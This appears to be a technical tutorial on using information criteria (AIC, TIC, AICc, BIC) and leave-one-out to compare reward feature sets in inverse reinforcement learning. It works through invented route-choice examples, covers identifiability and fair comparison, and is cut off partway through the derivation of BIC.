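# Information criteria and approximate leave-one-out for comparing reward feature sets

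## Reward feature sets as rival predictions of behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods for inferring what someone wants from a record of what they did. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, which assigns a number to each state or action, and searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. IRL starts with the behaviour and infers the reward function. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced the problem in 2000 to model how people and animals learn, and to give machines a reward for tasks where nobody knows how to write one down. Economists had by then spent more than a decade on a near-identical problem, which they call dynamic discrete choice. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) shows that the two fields ended up with much the same formulas.

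For route choice, *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) reports a 16–24% improvement in route quality from a reward learned on real trips. According to Rawat and Rust, that study used 360 million parameters and 110 million trips. Most studies are far smaller, and researchers choose by hand what the reward may depend on. A driver might care about travel time, turns, hills, tolls or the view. The feature set consists of the measured properties that the analyst includes in the reward.

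The analyst cannot observe the driver's true reward, so must check the list of features through its predictions. With a model of how rewards turn into choices, each feature set gives a probability to every decision in the record, and the analyst can compare two feature sets as rival predictions of the same behaviour.

### From weights to choices

The standard setting is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, the actions open in each state, the probability that an action leads to each possible next state, a discount factor γ that shrinks rewards further in the future, and the reward r. On a road network a state is a junction, an action is a road out of it, and the next state follows with certainty. The simplest reward is a weighted sum of K features:

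r(s,a) = θ₁f₁(s,a) + θ₂f₂(s,a) + … + θₖfₖ(s,a), with k = K in the last term

Each f is a known measurement, such as the minutes a road takes or whether there is a turn (1 if so, 0 if not), and each θ is an unknown weight. If a minute has weight −0.3 and a turn has weight −0.5, the driver will accept up to about 1.7 extra minutes to avoid one turn.

Transport researchers use the same construction in the recursive logit model, which breaks a route into a sequence of road-by-road choices. *Equilibrium-Constrained Estimation of Recursive Logit Choice Models* (2025) writes the utility of each step as a linear function of attributes such as travel time, cost and congestion. *A tutorial on recursive models for analyzing and predicting path choice behavior* (Zimmermann and Frejinger, 2019) explicitly links such models to IRL. *A deep inverse reinforcement learning approach to route choice modeling*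 (2022) argues that simple linear utilities, whose features must add up road by road, limit a model's ability to capture nonlinear effects or the context of a trip.

A reward does not yet predict anything, because real people do not always take the best road. The soft-optimal policy, also called Boltzmann-rational or maximum-entropy, fills the gap by making the probability of an action grow exponentially with its long-run value. Three equations define it:

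Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ × (expected V at the next state)

V(s) = log of the sum, over all actions a open in s, of exp(Q(s,a))

P(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a) − V(s))

Q is the value of taking an action now and acting soft-optimally afterwards. V is the value of being in a state before choosing an action. Subtracting V from Q makes the action probabilities add up to one. Q and V depend on each other, so a computer solves for them together. In the recursive logit model, V is zero at the destination, which gives the calculation a fixed reference point.

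Suppose that two roads lead from a junction straight to work and that there is no discounting. The faster road takes 10 minutes and has 2 turns; the slower takes 14 minutes and has 1 turn. With the weights above, their Q values are −4.0 and −4.7. V is then −3.60, and the probabilities are exp(−0.40) = 0.67 for the faster road and exp(−1.10) = 0.33 for the slower. Doubling both weights would change the probabilities to about 0.80 and 0.20. The size of the weights therefore reflects both the noise level and the strength of preference, so the formula does not need the separate noise scale that economists often include.

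Economists and computer scientists interpret the randomness differently but arrive at the same choice probabilities. Economists assume that the driver always picks the best road given the circumstances, some of which the analyst cannot see, and that the effects of these unseen circumstances follow a bell-like distribution called the extreme-value distribution. Most IRL work instead treats the policy itself as random.

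Some "Boltzmann-rational" models don't use this Q. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Abate and colleagues, 2024) exponentiates the ordinary optimal value, which assumes that the agent will act perfectly from the next step on. The difference matters at junctions with many decent exits. When two continuations are equally good, the soft V is log 2 (about 0.69) higher than the value of either one, whereas the ordinary optimal value is the same as if there were only one. The same features can therefore yield different probabilities under the two behaviour models.

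### The log-likelihood of a feature set

Given the weights, the log-likelihood of a record is a sum over decisions. Levine, Popović and Koltun, in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, write it in the form that the rest of the subject builds on:

log-likelihood = sum over all recorded decisions of [Q(s,a) − V(s)]

At the invented junction, a driver who takes the faster road adds −0.40 to the total, and one who takes the slower road adds −1.10. Strictly, the probability of a record also includes the probability that each action led where it did. Those terms do not depend on the reward, so they cancel in a comparison of two feature sets that share the same transitions.

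The sum assumes that the current state contains everything that matters for the next choice. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026) lists memory, habitual plans, unobserved information and attributes of whole routes among the things recursive models can leave out. A feature set may score badly because the state description is poor, even if the drivers care about its features.

Fitting means finding the weights that maximise the log-likelihood. For a linear reward, the model's expected total of each feature at those weights equals the total in the record. For example, if drivers made 900 turns, the fitted model's expected number of turns is also 900. Rawat and Rust derive this from the gradient of the log-likelihood, which is the observed feature total minus the expected one (with later steps discounted).

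### Twenty commuters

In this invented example, twenty commuters make 400 route decisions in total. Feature set A contains time and turns, and set B adds hills, traffic lights and scenery.

| Feature set | Weights | Maximised log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| A: time, turns | 2 | −230.0 |
| B: time, turns, hills, traffic lights, scenery | 5 | −225.5 |

If every decision had been between two roads, tossing a coin would have scored −277.3. Set B makes the full record about 90 times as probable as set A does, since exp(4.5) is roughly 90. The improvement looks much smaller per decision, with the geometric mean of the probabilities rising from 0.563 to 0.569.

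Set B could not have fit worse than set A, because it makes exactly the same predictions when hills, lights and scenery have a weight of zero. The search for the best five weights includes that option, so its maximum is at least as high. Two feature sets are nested when one is a special case of the other in this way. Nesting depends on the predictions each set can produce, which the feature names may not show. For example, a set with "minutes on hilly roads" and "minutes on flat roads" contains the set with "total minutes", because equal weights on the two give total minutes back. Two sets are non-nested when neither is a special case of the other, as with {time, turns} and {distance, scenery}. Then neither is guaranteed to fit better, although a larger set still has more freedom to fit the record.

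Suppose the commuters do not care about scenery at all. Over 400 decisions, they will still, by chance, have taken the scenic road slightly more or less often than time and turns would predict. Fitting set B means matching the scenery total, including this chance variation, so the scenery weight comes out slightly away from zero and the log-likelihood goes up. This is overfitting, in which the weights fit chance patterns in the data that will not recur.

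In large samples of independent decisions, each irrelevant weight raises the maximised log-likelihood by half a unit on average and lowers the score on new decisions by about the same amount. *Understanding predictive information criteria for Bayesian models* (Gelman, Hwang and Vehtari, 2013) accordingly describes one unit per fitted parameter as the simplest correction for what chance adds to the fit, and this is the penalty in AIC. A better fit alone is not evidence for set B, because chance would improve its fit by about 1.5 even if its three extra weights were irrelevant. The actual improvement of 4.5 is some evidence, and how strong it is depends on the criterion.

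Rawat and Rust describe a limiting case showing that good fit alone is weak evidence for a feature set. If the reward of each action equals the logarithm of the probability with which people choose it in that state, the soft-optimal policy reproduces those probabilities perfectly. A feature set with a separate indicator for every road at every junction can express such a reward. It would match the observed frequencies of any commuters, even ones who chose at random, but would give no prediction for a road that opens next month.

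### Two targets: new decisions and the whole record

A criterion that corrects for flexibility has to estimate something, and the common ones estimate two different things.

One target is the expected log predictive density, or elpd. Fit a feature set to the 400 recorded decisions, then imagine 400 fresh decisions from the same source. The elpd is the log probability that the fitted model is expected to give to the new decisions, scored one at a time and added up. Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry (2015), in *Practical Bayesian model evaluation using leave-one-out cross-validation and WAIC*, define it as

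elpd = sum over i = 1 to n of the average of log p(ỹᵢ | y), taken over the true distribution of the new observation ỹᵢ

where y is the recorded data and n its number of units. In a Bayesian analysis, p(ỹᵢ | y) averages over all the weights that remain plausible after fitting; AIC uses the single best-fitting set of weights instead. The logarithm rewards honest probabilities: no forecaster can improve the expected score by reporting odds other than the ones they believe.

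Since the true distribution is unknown, nobody can calculate elpd directly. The score on the data used for fitting is too optimistic, for the reason set B illustrates. AIC and WAIC subtract a correction from that score, while leave-one-out predicts each unit from a fit to all the others. The elpd being estimated is that of the model fitted to the recorded data. *Uncertainty in Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation Based Model Comparison* (2020) distinguishes this from the average over all the data sets that might have been recorded. With only 400 decisions, a feature set that does well on average could still predict poorly when fitted to the recorded data.

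The other target is the marginal likelihood, which BIC approximates on a log scale. It measures how well a feature set predicts the record before any of the data are used to fit the weights. The analyst chooses a prior, a distribution over weights that seemed plausible beforehand, and draws many sets of weights from it. The analyst then computes the probability that each draw gives to all 400 decisions together and averages these probabilities. Set B's prior is spread over five weights, and in some draws commuters detour across town for a view. Those draws make the actual record very improbable and lower the average, unless the extra features make the record probable enough in other draws to compensate.

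The log marginal likelihood can also be written as a sum of log scores for successive forecasts, as Fong and Holmes (2019) do in *On the marginal likelihood and cross-validation*. The prior alone predicts the first decision, the prior updated on that decision predicts the second, and so on. Elpd measures only how well the model predicts after learning from the full record, whereas the marginal likelihood also counts the early forecasts, made with little or no data. Fong and Holmes calculate that 10% of the terms come from predictions that used, on average, less than 5% of the data.

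This makes the prior far more important than it is for ordinary prediction. Fong and Holmes simulated 100 observations from a straight line with slope 0.5 and compared a constant, a straight line and a quadratic. With a prior variance of 1 on the coefficients, the log marginal likelihood was higher for the straight line than for the constant, −156.26 against −158.82. When they raised that variance to 10,000, the straight line fell to −160.81 and the constant scored best. They then scored the same models only on predictions made after training on 10% of the data. The straight line scored best under both priors, and its score changed only from −150.77 to −150.91.

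A prior standard deviation of 100 for a slope of 0.5 is careless, but this mistake is easy to make with reward weights because their size depends on the units. Measuring time in hours instead of minutes multiplies its weight by 60, so a prior that was reasonable for one unit is badly off for the other.

There is still an argument for the marginal likelihood. Fong and Holmes prove that, within Bayesian inference, it is the only running score whose total does not depend on the order in which exchangeable data arrive. Unlike elpd, it also determines how the odds between two hypotheses, each with its prior, should shift given the whole record. But it is no substitute for a measure of predictive accuracy. Lotfi (2022) shows in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* that it can even correlate negatively with performance on new data, and *Are you using test log-likelihood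 correctly?* (2022) points out that a higher marginal likelihood need not mean better forecasts even when new data come from the same distribution as the old.

The choice of score tends to depend on the researcher's purpose. *Some models are useful, but how do we know which ones?* (2022) finds that researchers testing scientific theories favour scores computed from the prior, while machine-learning researchers almost always score a model after fitting. An analyst who wants to forecast next month's commutes has little reason to penalise set B for what it would have predicted before the first trip. Someone testing whether commuters care about scenery may have good reason to penalise it, if they are ready to defend their prior.

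### The scale of the scores

Log-likelihood, elpd and log marginal likelihood are log scores, and higher is better. AIC, BIC and most published tables of WAIC use the same kind of score multiplied by −2, so lower is better. Gelman and colleagues attribute this factor to statisticians' long use of the deviance, which is −2 times the log-likelihood.

| | Log scale (higher is better) | −2 scale (lower is better) |
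|---|---|---|
| Set A, before any penalty | −230.0 | 460.0 |
| Set B, before any penalty | −225.5 | 451.0 |
| Advantage of B | 4.5 | 9.0 |

From here on, log-likelihood, elpd and log marginal likelihood are on the log scale, and AIC, BIC and WAIC are on the −2 scale, unless otherwise stated. A gap of 9 between two AIC values is the same size as a gap of 4.5 in elpd, because the −2 scale doubles the size of every difference. Some published work uses other conventions. Sumio Watanabe's original WAIC is an average per observation without the factor of 2. Gelman and colleagues use "elpd" for a single new observation and "elppd" for the sum over n new observations, which later papers and the definition above call elpd.

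## Setting up a fair comparison

Set B's advantage of 4.5 is meaningful only if both log-likelihoods are computed on the same 400 decisions, with the same options at each decision and the same model of how commuters plan. Fitting software reports a total whether or not these conditions hold, so the analyst has to check them before computing any criterion. Computing AIC and BIC also requires the number of parameters that the data can determine, which is often smaller than the number of weights in the program.

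### The same data for every candidate

Missing measurements can easily spoil a comparison. Suppose the map has no hill data at 20 of the 400 decisions, and the program silently drops those rows when it fits set B. At set A's average of −0.575 per decision, losing 20 terms raises B's total by about 11.5, more than twice B's real advantage over A. Fitting and scoring both sets on the 380 decisions that have every feature for every candidate fixes this.

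Every candidate should also use the same cut-off for where a trajectory ends. If a GPS trace stops two junctions short of work, an analyst who keeps the partial trip for one candidate must keep it for the others. The model also needs a value for the place where the record stops, because that value affects the choices just before it. The rule for setting this value should be the same for every candidate.

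Candidates must also share the same set of actions. At the junction described earlier, the two roads had Q values of −4.0 and −4.7. Adding a U-turn with a Q value of −6.0 lowers the log probability of each road by 0.087. Over 400 such decisions, the total log likelihood falls by about 35, even if no commuter considered turning round. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite earlier work in which using the wrong choice set was sometimes catastrophic for the inferred reward.

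Some programs score whole routes instead of single actions. For trips without discounting, on a network where each action leads to a certain next state, *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* shows that the action probabilities multiply to a simple expression:

log P(route) = (total reward along the route) − V(start)

Here V(start) is the log of the sum of exp(total reward) over every feasible route. This sum is the normaliser, which makes the route probabilities add up to one. If a program computes it exactly, route scores and action scores agree.

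Nobody can list every route on a real network, so route-based models sum over a sampled or generated choice set. If 1,000 routes are equally good, each has a log probability of −6.9. A model that lists only 20 of them, including the one taken, gives that route −3.0. The difference of 3.9 per trip comes from the shorter list, not from the features. Guided cost learning, a neural form of IRL that Rawat and Rust describe, estimates the normaliser from sampled trajectories, reweighted to correct for how they were drawn. Even when the reweighted sum is right on average, its logarithm is too low on average, so the log-likelihood is too high. The size of this error also varies with the reward. The safest course is to take each fitted reward, solve for V exactly and score every decision with the resulting action probabilities.

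When the outcome of an action is uncertain, two objectives can give different scores even if both are calculated exactly. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) compares the action-level log-likelihood with a common trajectory-level objective, which has the same form as the route expression above. It shows that the two differ by a term for luck in the transitions, which averages zero over infinite data but not in a finite record. A driver who happens on a clear road collects more reward than expected, which raises the trajectory-level score even though the driver's choices were no more probable.

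When actions are continuous, a model's log score depends on the units. If the action is a driving speed in km/h, the model gives a probability density per km/h. Converting the same speeds to metres per second multiplies the density by 3.6, which adds 1.28 to the log score of each decision, or 512 over 400 decisions. A model that instead sorts speeds into bins 5 km/h wide gives ordinary probabilities, each roughly five times the density per km/h, so it would score about 1.61 higher per decision while predicting the same behaviour. A fair comparison integrates the density over each bin and scores both models on the bins.

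### Planner, discount factor and rationality coefficient

A planner is the part of the model that turns a reward into action probabilities. If set A uses the soft-optimal Q and set B uses the ordinary optimal Q, the difference in their scores reflects the planners as well as the features. Methods that share the label "maximum entropy" can also use different planners. Rawat and Rust point out that the original 2008 method maximises the entropy of whole trajectories, including the randomness of the environment, which biases it towards risk. The causal version of 2010 counts only the randomness of the choices. The two methods are equivalent when every action has a certain outcome.

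The discount factor needs the same treatment. Analysts often fix it in advance, though some estimate it. An analyst who fixes it at 1 for set A and estimates it for set B cannot tell how much of B's gain comes from the extra features. A feature can also compensate for a wrong discount factor. If commuters care more about the next ten minutes than about the rest of the trip, a feature such as "minutes driven near home" may fit the morning data well because those minutes come first. Estimating one discount factor for each candidate reduces this risk.

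The rationality coefficient, here called β, sets how strongly choices follow values:

P(a|s) is proportional to exp(β × Q(s,a))

When a candidate's weights are free, their scale already sets the noise level, so β is usually fixed at 1 in every candidate. That scale can't adjust if the weights were fixed beforehand. For example, an earlier study might supply weights of −1 per minute and −1.67 per turn. The trade-off between minutes and turns matches the one used so far, but with β = 1 the faster road gets a probability of 0.91 instead of 0.67. This candidate could lose only because its noise level is wrong. Giving it a free β, which would be fitted at about 0.3, makes the comparison fair but adds one parameter.

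The whole planner can't be estimated along with the reward. Skalse and Abate cite impossibility theorems for learning the reward and the behavioural model together from one stream of data. They also note that people seem to discount hyperbolically and are often sensitive to risk, while most IRL models assume neither. Since the shared planner will be wrong to some degree, it is worth repeating the comparison under a second plausible planner to see whether the ranking of the feature sets changes.

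### Decisions, trips or people

Under a Markov policy, earlier turns don't help predict the next one once the analyst knows the junction and the weights. The decisions are then conditionally independent given the state, though they are still related because each turn determines the next junction. In the economists' version, conditional independence also requires the unseen circumstances at one decision to be independent of those at the next, given the observed state. Rawat and Rust call that assumption restrictive and say that computational considerations drive it.

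Conditional independence also requires everyone to share the same weights. Suppose half of the twenty commuters take the scenic road on 90% of mornings and the other half on 10%. A model with one set of weights predicts a 50% chance of the scenic road every morning. But someone who took the scenic road yesterday has an 82% chance of taking it today, because yesterday's choice is evidence of which group they belong to. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* lists such persistent traveller effects as a source of correlation across repeated trips.

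With 20 decisions from each of the 20 commuters, the share of scenic choices estimates the population average only about as precisely as 30 decisions by 30 different people would. Treating the 400 decisions as independent would make the evidence look far stronger than it is.

The right unit of observation depends on which new data the model should predict. To predict next month's trips by the same twenty commuters, the analyst can give each person their own weights and keep the decision as the unit. To predict trips by commuters who are not in the record, the analyst should use the person as the unit. A trip is a sensible unit when a plan or habit links the decisions within it but different trips are close to independent. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour use the trajectory as their unit, so their n is the number of trajectories.

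With shared weights, grouping decisions by trip or by person does not change the total log-likelihood. It changes the number of units, which affects BIC, and it changes what leave-one-out removes at each step.

If weights vary from person to person, the log-likelihood for someone new is no longer a sum over decisions. The analyst has to compute the probability of that person's whole record under each possible set of weights, then average those probabilities. In the scenic example, the probability that a new commuter takes the scenic road twice in a row is 0.41. Multiplying the average probabilities for the two trips would give 0.25.

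### Reward changes that leave behaviour alone

AIC and BIC penalise parameters, but some parameters in a reward cannot affect its predictions. The simplest example is a constant offset. In an endless task with discounting, adding 5 to every reward raises all values equally and leaves the policy unchanged. When trips end, however, a constant can change which route is best. Adding −1 to every road lowers the total for an eight-road route by three points more than for a five-road route, so the constant acts as a feature that counts roads.

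Potential shaping is a broader family of invisible changes, which Andrew Ng and colleagues described in 1999. Choose any number Φ(s) for each state and change the reward to

r′(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ × (expected Φ at the next state) − Φ(s)

The new Q and V each equal their old values minus Φ(s). Action probabilities depend only on Q − V, so Φ cancels. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains that the policy depends on the action values only through their differences within a state.

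Shaping can occur in ordinary features. Suppose set B measures hills as the change in altitude along each road, positive uphill and negative downhill. Without discounting, these changes add up to the altitude of work minus the altitude of home on every route, so the feature's weight cannot affect any prediction. Counting only the metres climbed would solve the problem, because that total differs between routes.

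Other weights are undetermined because the recorded choices don't depend on them. If no toll road was reachable from any recorded junction, the toll weight could take any value. The weight on a commuter's age is also undetermined if age adds the same amount to every option. However, if toll roads were available and nobody took one, the log-likelihood keeps rising as the toll weight becomes more negative, so it has no maximum at any finite weight.

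Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separate ambiguity that comes from how the reward is written from ambiguity that further experiments can remove. For agents that always choose optimally, they place offsets and positive rescaling in the first group. Rescaling the reward changes a soft-optimal agent's behaviour unless β changes to compensate. The ambiguity caused by the missing toll data belongs in the second group, since observing commuters near a toll road would help resolve it.

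### Counting with the Fisher information

The Fisher information matrix measures how sharply the predictions respond to each combination of weights. For the recorded states it is

I = sum over recorded decisions of [sum over actions a of P(a|s) × g(s,a) × g(s,a)ᵀ]

where g(s,a) lists the derivatives of log P(a|s) with respect to the weights. The superscript ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row, so each product is a square table. The rank of the matrix is the number of independent directions in which changing the weights changes the predictions, and this is the number of identifiable parameters. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour likewise read the identifiability of parameter directions from the curvature of their IRL loss.

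Suppose every recorded decision takes place at the invented junction. The faster road saves 4 minutes and adds 1 turn. The information from one decision is

0.22 × [16, −4; −4, 1]

where 0.22 is 0.67 × 0.33 and the semicolon separates the rows. The lower row is −1/4 of the upper one, so the rank is one. The data determine only the combination −4 × (minute weight) + (turn weight), which equals 0.7. A commuter who ignores turns and has a weight of −0.175 per minute would behave in exactly the same way. Set A has two weights here but one identifiable parameter. If the record also includes a junction where the faster road saves 2 minutes and 2 turns, the rank rises to two.

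For any candidate, the procedure is as follows.

1. Fit the weights until the log-likelihood stops improving. With uncertain transitions, start from several points, because Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that the fitting problem is then not convex in general and a search may stop at a local optimum.
2. Put the features on similar scales and compute I at the fitted weights. Include a derivative for any free discount factor or rationality coefficient.
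3. Find the eigenvalues of I and count those clearly above rounding error, for example above one hundred-millionth of the largest.
4. Repeat at a few nearby weights. A rank that is lower only at the fit may mean that a weight is running off to infinity.

An eigenvector with a zero eigenvalue shows which combination of weights has no effect. If a set contains minutes on hilly roads, minutes on flat roads and total minutes, one such combination raises the first two weights and lowers the third by the same amount. A combination with a small but truly nonzero eigenvalue still counts as a parameter, although the data constrain it only weakly.

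### Twenty-five states and four actions

The gap between entries and identifiable parameters is largest for a free reward table, which has a separate number for every state and action. With 25 states and 4 actions, the table has 100 entries. The policy has only 75 free probabilities, three per state, because the four action probabilities in each state must add up to one.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that nothing beyond these 75 values is recoverable. Take any policy that gives every action a positive probability, and choose any value v(s) for each state. With the discount factor and transitions known, and β = 1, exactly one reward produces both:

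r(s,a) = log P(a|s) + v(s) − γ × (expected v at the next state)

The 25 values of v are free, so 25 of the 100 dimensions have no effect on behaviour. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits an earlier version of this result to the economists Magnac and Thesmar in 2002. The theorem holds for every discount factor from 0 up to, but not including, 1, so a free table fits equally well at all of them. Estimating the discount factor adds no identifiable parameter.

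AIC adds two points per parameter on the −2 log-likelihood scale. The usual shortcut counts 100 parameters for the table, which gives a penalty of 200, but the correct count is 75, which gives 150. Suppose a rival model with 10 identifiable weights has a −2 log-likelihood 150 points worse than the table's. After adding the rival's penalty of 20, its AIC is 30 points better than the table's under the shortcut but 20 points worse under the correct count.

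The count depends on the environment and the record as well as the reward. The cases below assume discounting, an endless task and a 5-by-5 grid. Unless otherwise noted in the row, a move into a wall leaves the agent in place and the record covers every state.

| Reward and record | Entries | Identifiable |
|---|---|---|
| Free state-action table | 100 | 75 |
| The same, with 5 states never visited | 100 | 60 |
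| The same, with moves into walls removed | 80 | 55 |
| The same as the top row, with data from two sufficiently different environments | 100 | 99 |
| Reward that also depends on the next state | 2,500 | 75 |
| State-only reward | 25 | 24 |
| State-only reward, with moves into walls removed | 25 | 23 |

Two environments help because a shaping change that cannot be detected under one set of transitions can usually be detected under another. Cao and colleagues prove that the reward is then identifiable up to a constant if the environments differ enough. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) expresses this as a condition on the rank of a linear system, which must be one less than twice the number of states, or 49 here. If the environments are nearly alike, the additional directions exist but their estimates will be very noisy.

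The state-only rows follow from another result by Cao and colleagues. If every move takes the agent between a white square and a black one, as on a chessboard, rewards on the two colours can shift in opposite directions without affecting any choice, which removes one more parameter. Allowing the agent to stay in place breaks this alternation between colours.

A known finite horizon can also raise the count. Cao and colleagues extend a result by Kim and colleagues to show that, with a finite horizon, a reward that does not change over time can be identified up to a constant if the paths are varied enough and the reward at the end is known. In later work, Skalse and Abate analyse rewards that depend on the next state, as well as both Boltzmann-rational and fully optimal agents, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour treat continuous states and actions.

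Economists often avoid the surplus entries by fixing the reward of one "anchor" action in each state, usually at zero. For a free table, this leaves 75 numbers to estimate and doesn't change the best log-likelihood. For a reward built from a few features, fixing an action's reward usually restricts the model and can change its predictions, so the analyst should do it for every candidate or for none.

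## Computing AIC and BIC for a linear reward

Once the analyst has the maximised log-likelihood and the number of identifiable parameters, each criterion takes one line of arithmetic:

AIC = 2k − 2 log L

BIC = k log n − 2 log L

Here L is the maximised likelihood, k is the number of identifiable parameters and n is the number of units of observation. Logarithms are natural, and lower values are better. Both formulas assume an ordinary maximum-likelihood fit, since a penalised reward requires a different parameter count.

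If the Fisher information for the twenty commuters has full rank, k is 2 for set A (time and turns) and 5 for set B, which adds hills, traffic lights and scenery.

| Criterion | Points added per weight | Set A | Set B | Lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIC | 2.00 | 464.0 | 461.0 | B, by 3.0 |
| BIC, n = 400 decisions | 5.99 | 472.0 | 481.0 | A, by 9.0 |
| BIC, n = 20 people | 3.00 | 466.0 | 466.0 | tie |

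Set B fits 9 points better than set A on this scale and has three more weights, so it ranks above A if the criterion adds less than 3 points per weight and below A if it adds more. Each criterion's penalty depends on assumptions that human choices can violate.

### Where AIC's two points come from

The maximised log-likelihood exceeds the score to expect on new decisions, and AIC subtracts an estimate of the excess. Write θ̂ for the fitted weights and θ₀ for the weights that would predict best if the analyst had unlimited data. Kitagawa (2025), in *Information Criterion for the Gaussian and/or Laplace Distribution Models*, divides the excess into three parts:

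- On the recorded decisions, θ̂ scores higher than θ₀, because the search chose θ̂ to suit that record.
- The record may be easier or harder to predict than usual, even with θ₀. This difference averages zero.
- On new decisions, θ̂ scores lower than θ₀.

The shape of the log-likelihood gives the size of the gain on the record and the loss on new decisions. Take a single weight. Near its peak the log-likelihood is close to a parabola, and a weight at distance d from the peak scores lower by ½Jd², where J is the curvature. Statisticians call the slope at θ₀ the score. It would be zero if the record matched the long-run averages exactly, but chance makes it positive or negative. Let I be its variance. A parabola with slope u and curvature J has its peak at a distance of u/J, so d² averages I/J², and the gain on the record averages

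½ × J × I/J² = I/(2J)

The loss on new decisions has the same average size because the expected log-likelihood has nearly the same curvature. Together, the two make the maximised log-likelihood too high by I/J.

For example, a dataset might contain 400 decisions like the one at the invented junction, where the probabilities were 0.67 and 0.33, with a feature that differs by one between the two roads. Each decision adds 0.67 × 0.33 = 0.22 to the curvature, so J is about 89. If the model is correct, the variance of the score is also 89. The fitted weight then typically differs from θ₀ by 0.11, which accounts for the half-unit gain and half-unit loss per weight mentioned earlier.

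With several weights, J and I become square tables with one row per weight, and the excess is

trace(J⁻¹I)

where the trace is the sum of the diagonal entries. (The previous section used I for the Fisher information, which averages over the model's own action probabilities. Here I is the variance of the score under the commuters' actual behaviour.) *Information criteria for non-normalized models* (2019) notes that I and J coincide when the model includes the true distribution. J⁻¹I is then the identity matrix, whose trace is k. Subtracting k from the log-likelihood and multiplying by −2 gives AIC.

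### When the soft-optimal model is wrong

A soft-optimal model of people is almost never correct in this sense. In the economists' version that Rawat and Rust describe, the effects of unseen circumstances must follow the extreme-value distribution and simply add to the reward of each action. The features, discount factor and commuters' beliefs about traffic must also be right, and all twenty commuters must share one set of weights.

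Takeuchi's information criterion, from 1976, keeps the trace instead of replacing it with k:

TIC = 2 × trace(J⁻¹I) − 2 log L

In *Model selection principles in misspecified models*, Lv and Liu (2010) prove that the trace is the right large-sample correction for generalised linear models with independent observations, even when the model is wrong. These models include a logistic model of one-step choices between two roads. The observations need not be identically distributed, so commuters can face different junctions.

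Modest differences between people can double the trace. Suppose half the commuters take the scenic road on 62% of mornings and the other half on 38%, while the model gives everyone 50%. Over 20 mornings, the model predicts a variance of 5 in a commuter's number of scenic trips. The actual variance is about 10.5 because it includes the difference between the two groups, so the score variance is about 2.1 times the curvature.

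If the ratio is two for every weight, J⁻¹I is twice the identity matrix and its trace is 2k, so the penalty rises from 2 to 4 points per weight. Set A then scores 468 and set B 471, which reverses AIC's ranking. Set B loses its lead once the ratio passes 1.5. With 20 decisions per commuter, a correlation of 0.026 between the scores of any two decisions by the same person is enough to reach that point.

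To detect this, the analyst must add up each person's scores before computing their variance. Commuters as a group still choose the scenic road half the time, so the variance of a single choice is 0.25, as the model predicts. An analyst who calculated the variance decision by decision would get a trace of 1 for this weight and miss the problem. On a road network without discounting, each score is again the observed feature total minus the expected total, so a commuter who made 60 turns when the model expected 45 has a score of 15 for turns. The trace can also fall below k, for example when people alternate between two roads and their totals vary less than the model predicts.

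The trace is difficult to estimate in small samples. Kitagawa simulated data from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a normal distribution, and fitted a two-parameter normal distribution to them.

| Observations | True excess in log-likelihood | AIC's correction | Average estimated trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 3.87 | 2.00 | 2.59 |
| 100 | 3.57 | 2.00 | 3.17 |
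| 400 | 3.52 | 2.00 | 3.40 |
| 1,600 | 3.50 | 2.00 | 3.47 |

AIC's correction is too small regardless of the number of observations. The estimated trace is closer to the truth but still well below it at 25 observations, because small samples contain few of the extreme values that raise the score variance. When the data were normal, however, the estimated trace at 25 observations was 1.88, further from the true 2.27 than AIC's parameter count of 2.

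With only 20 people, the commuters' trace would be about as uncertain. Lv and Liu recommend computing the residuals from a larger model, so that missing features do not distort them. They then recommend estimating the score variance by bootstrap, which recomputes it on many resampled copies of the data. For the commuters, the bootstrap should resample whole people so that each person's choices stay together. If the trace is far above k, AIC's lead of 3 points is unreliable, which matters more than the trace's exact value.

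Analysts can also test for a mismatch between I and J. *Detection of Cognitive Diagnostic Model Misspecification using New Lancaster-Chesher Information Matrix Tests* (2026) uses the logarithm of trace(I⁻¹J)/k, which is zero when the two matrices are equal and −0.69 when I is twice J. A value far from zero indicates that the model is wrong, but a value near zero does not show that it is right.

### AICc and small samples

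AIC's derivation assumes a large sample. The usual small-sample version is

AICc = AIC + 2k(k + 1)/(n − k − 1)

The formula comes from regression with normally distributed noise. In small samples the fitted noise variance tends to be too low, so the model predicts too narrow a spread for new data. The correction is very accurate in that setting. For 25 normal observations and two parameters, it gives 2.273, and the excess in Kitagawa's simulation was 2.272.

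The formula breaks down as k approaches n. With n = 20, the added term is 684 points at k = 18. At k = 19 the formula divides by zero, and at k = 20 the added term is −840, so a badly overfitted model would appear to be the best.

A soft-optimal model has no noise variance to estimate, so the derivation does not carry over. *Bootstrap-based model selection criteria for beta regressions* (2014) notes that, in general, AICc depends on the model class, whereas AIC applies to any class. For the commuters, AICc with n = 400 gives 464.0 for set A and 461.2 for set B, almost the same as AIC. With n = 20 it gives 464.7 and 465.3, which puts A slightly ahead. For choice models, this reversal is best read as a sign that 20 people are too few for AIC's large-sample argument, not as evidence for set A.

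### Deriving BIC

BIC is derived from the marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the record averaged over the prior. *The Effective Sample Size in Bayesian Information Criterion* (Cho, Wu and Naveiras, 2022) gives the standard derivation, which uses the Laplace approximation.

1. Write the marginal likelihood as the integral of L(θ) × π(θ) over all weights, where π is the prior density.
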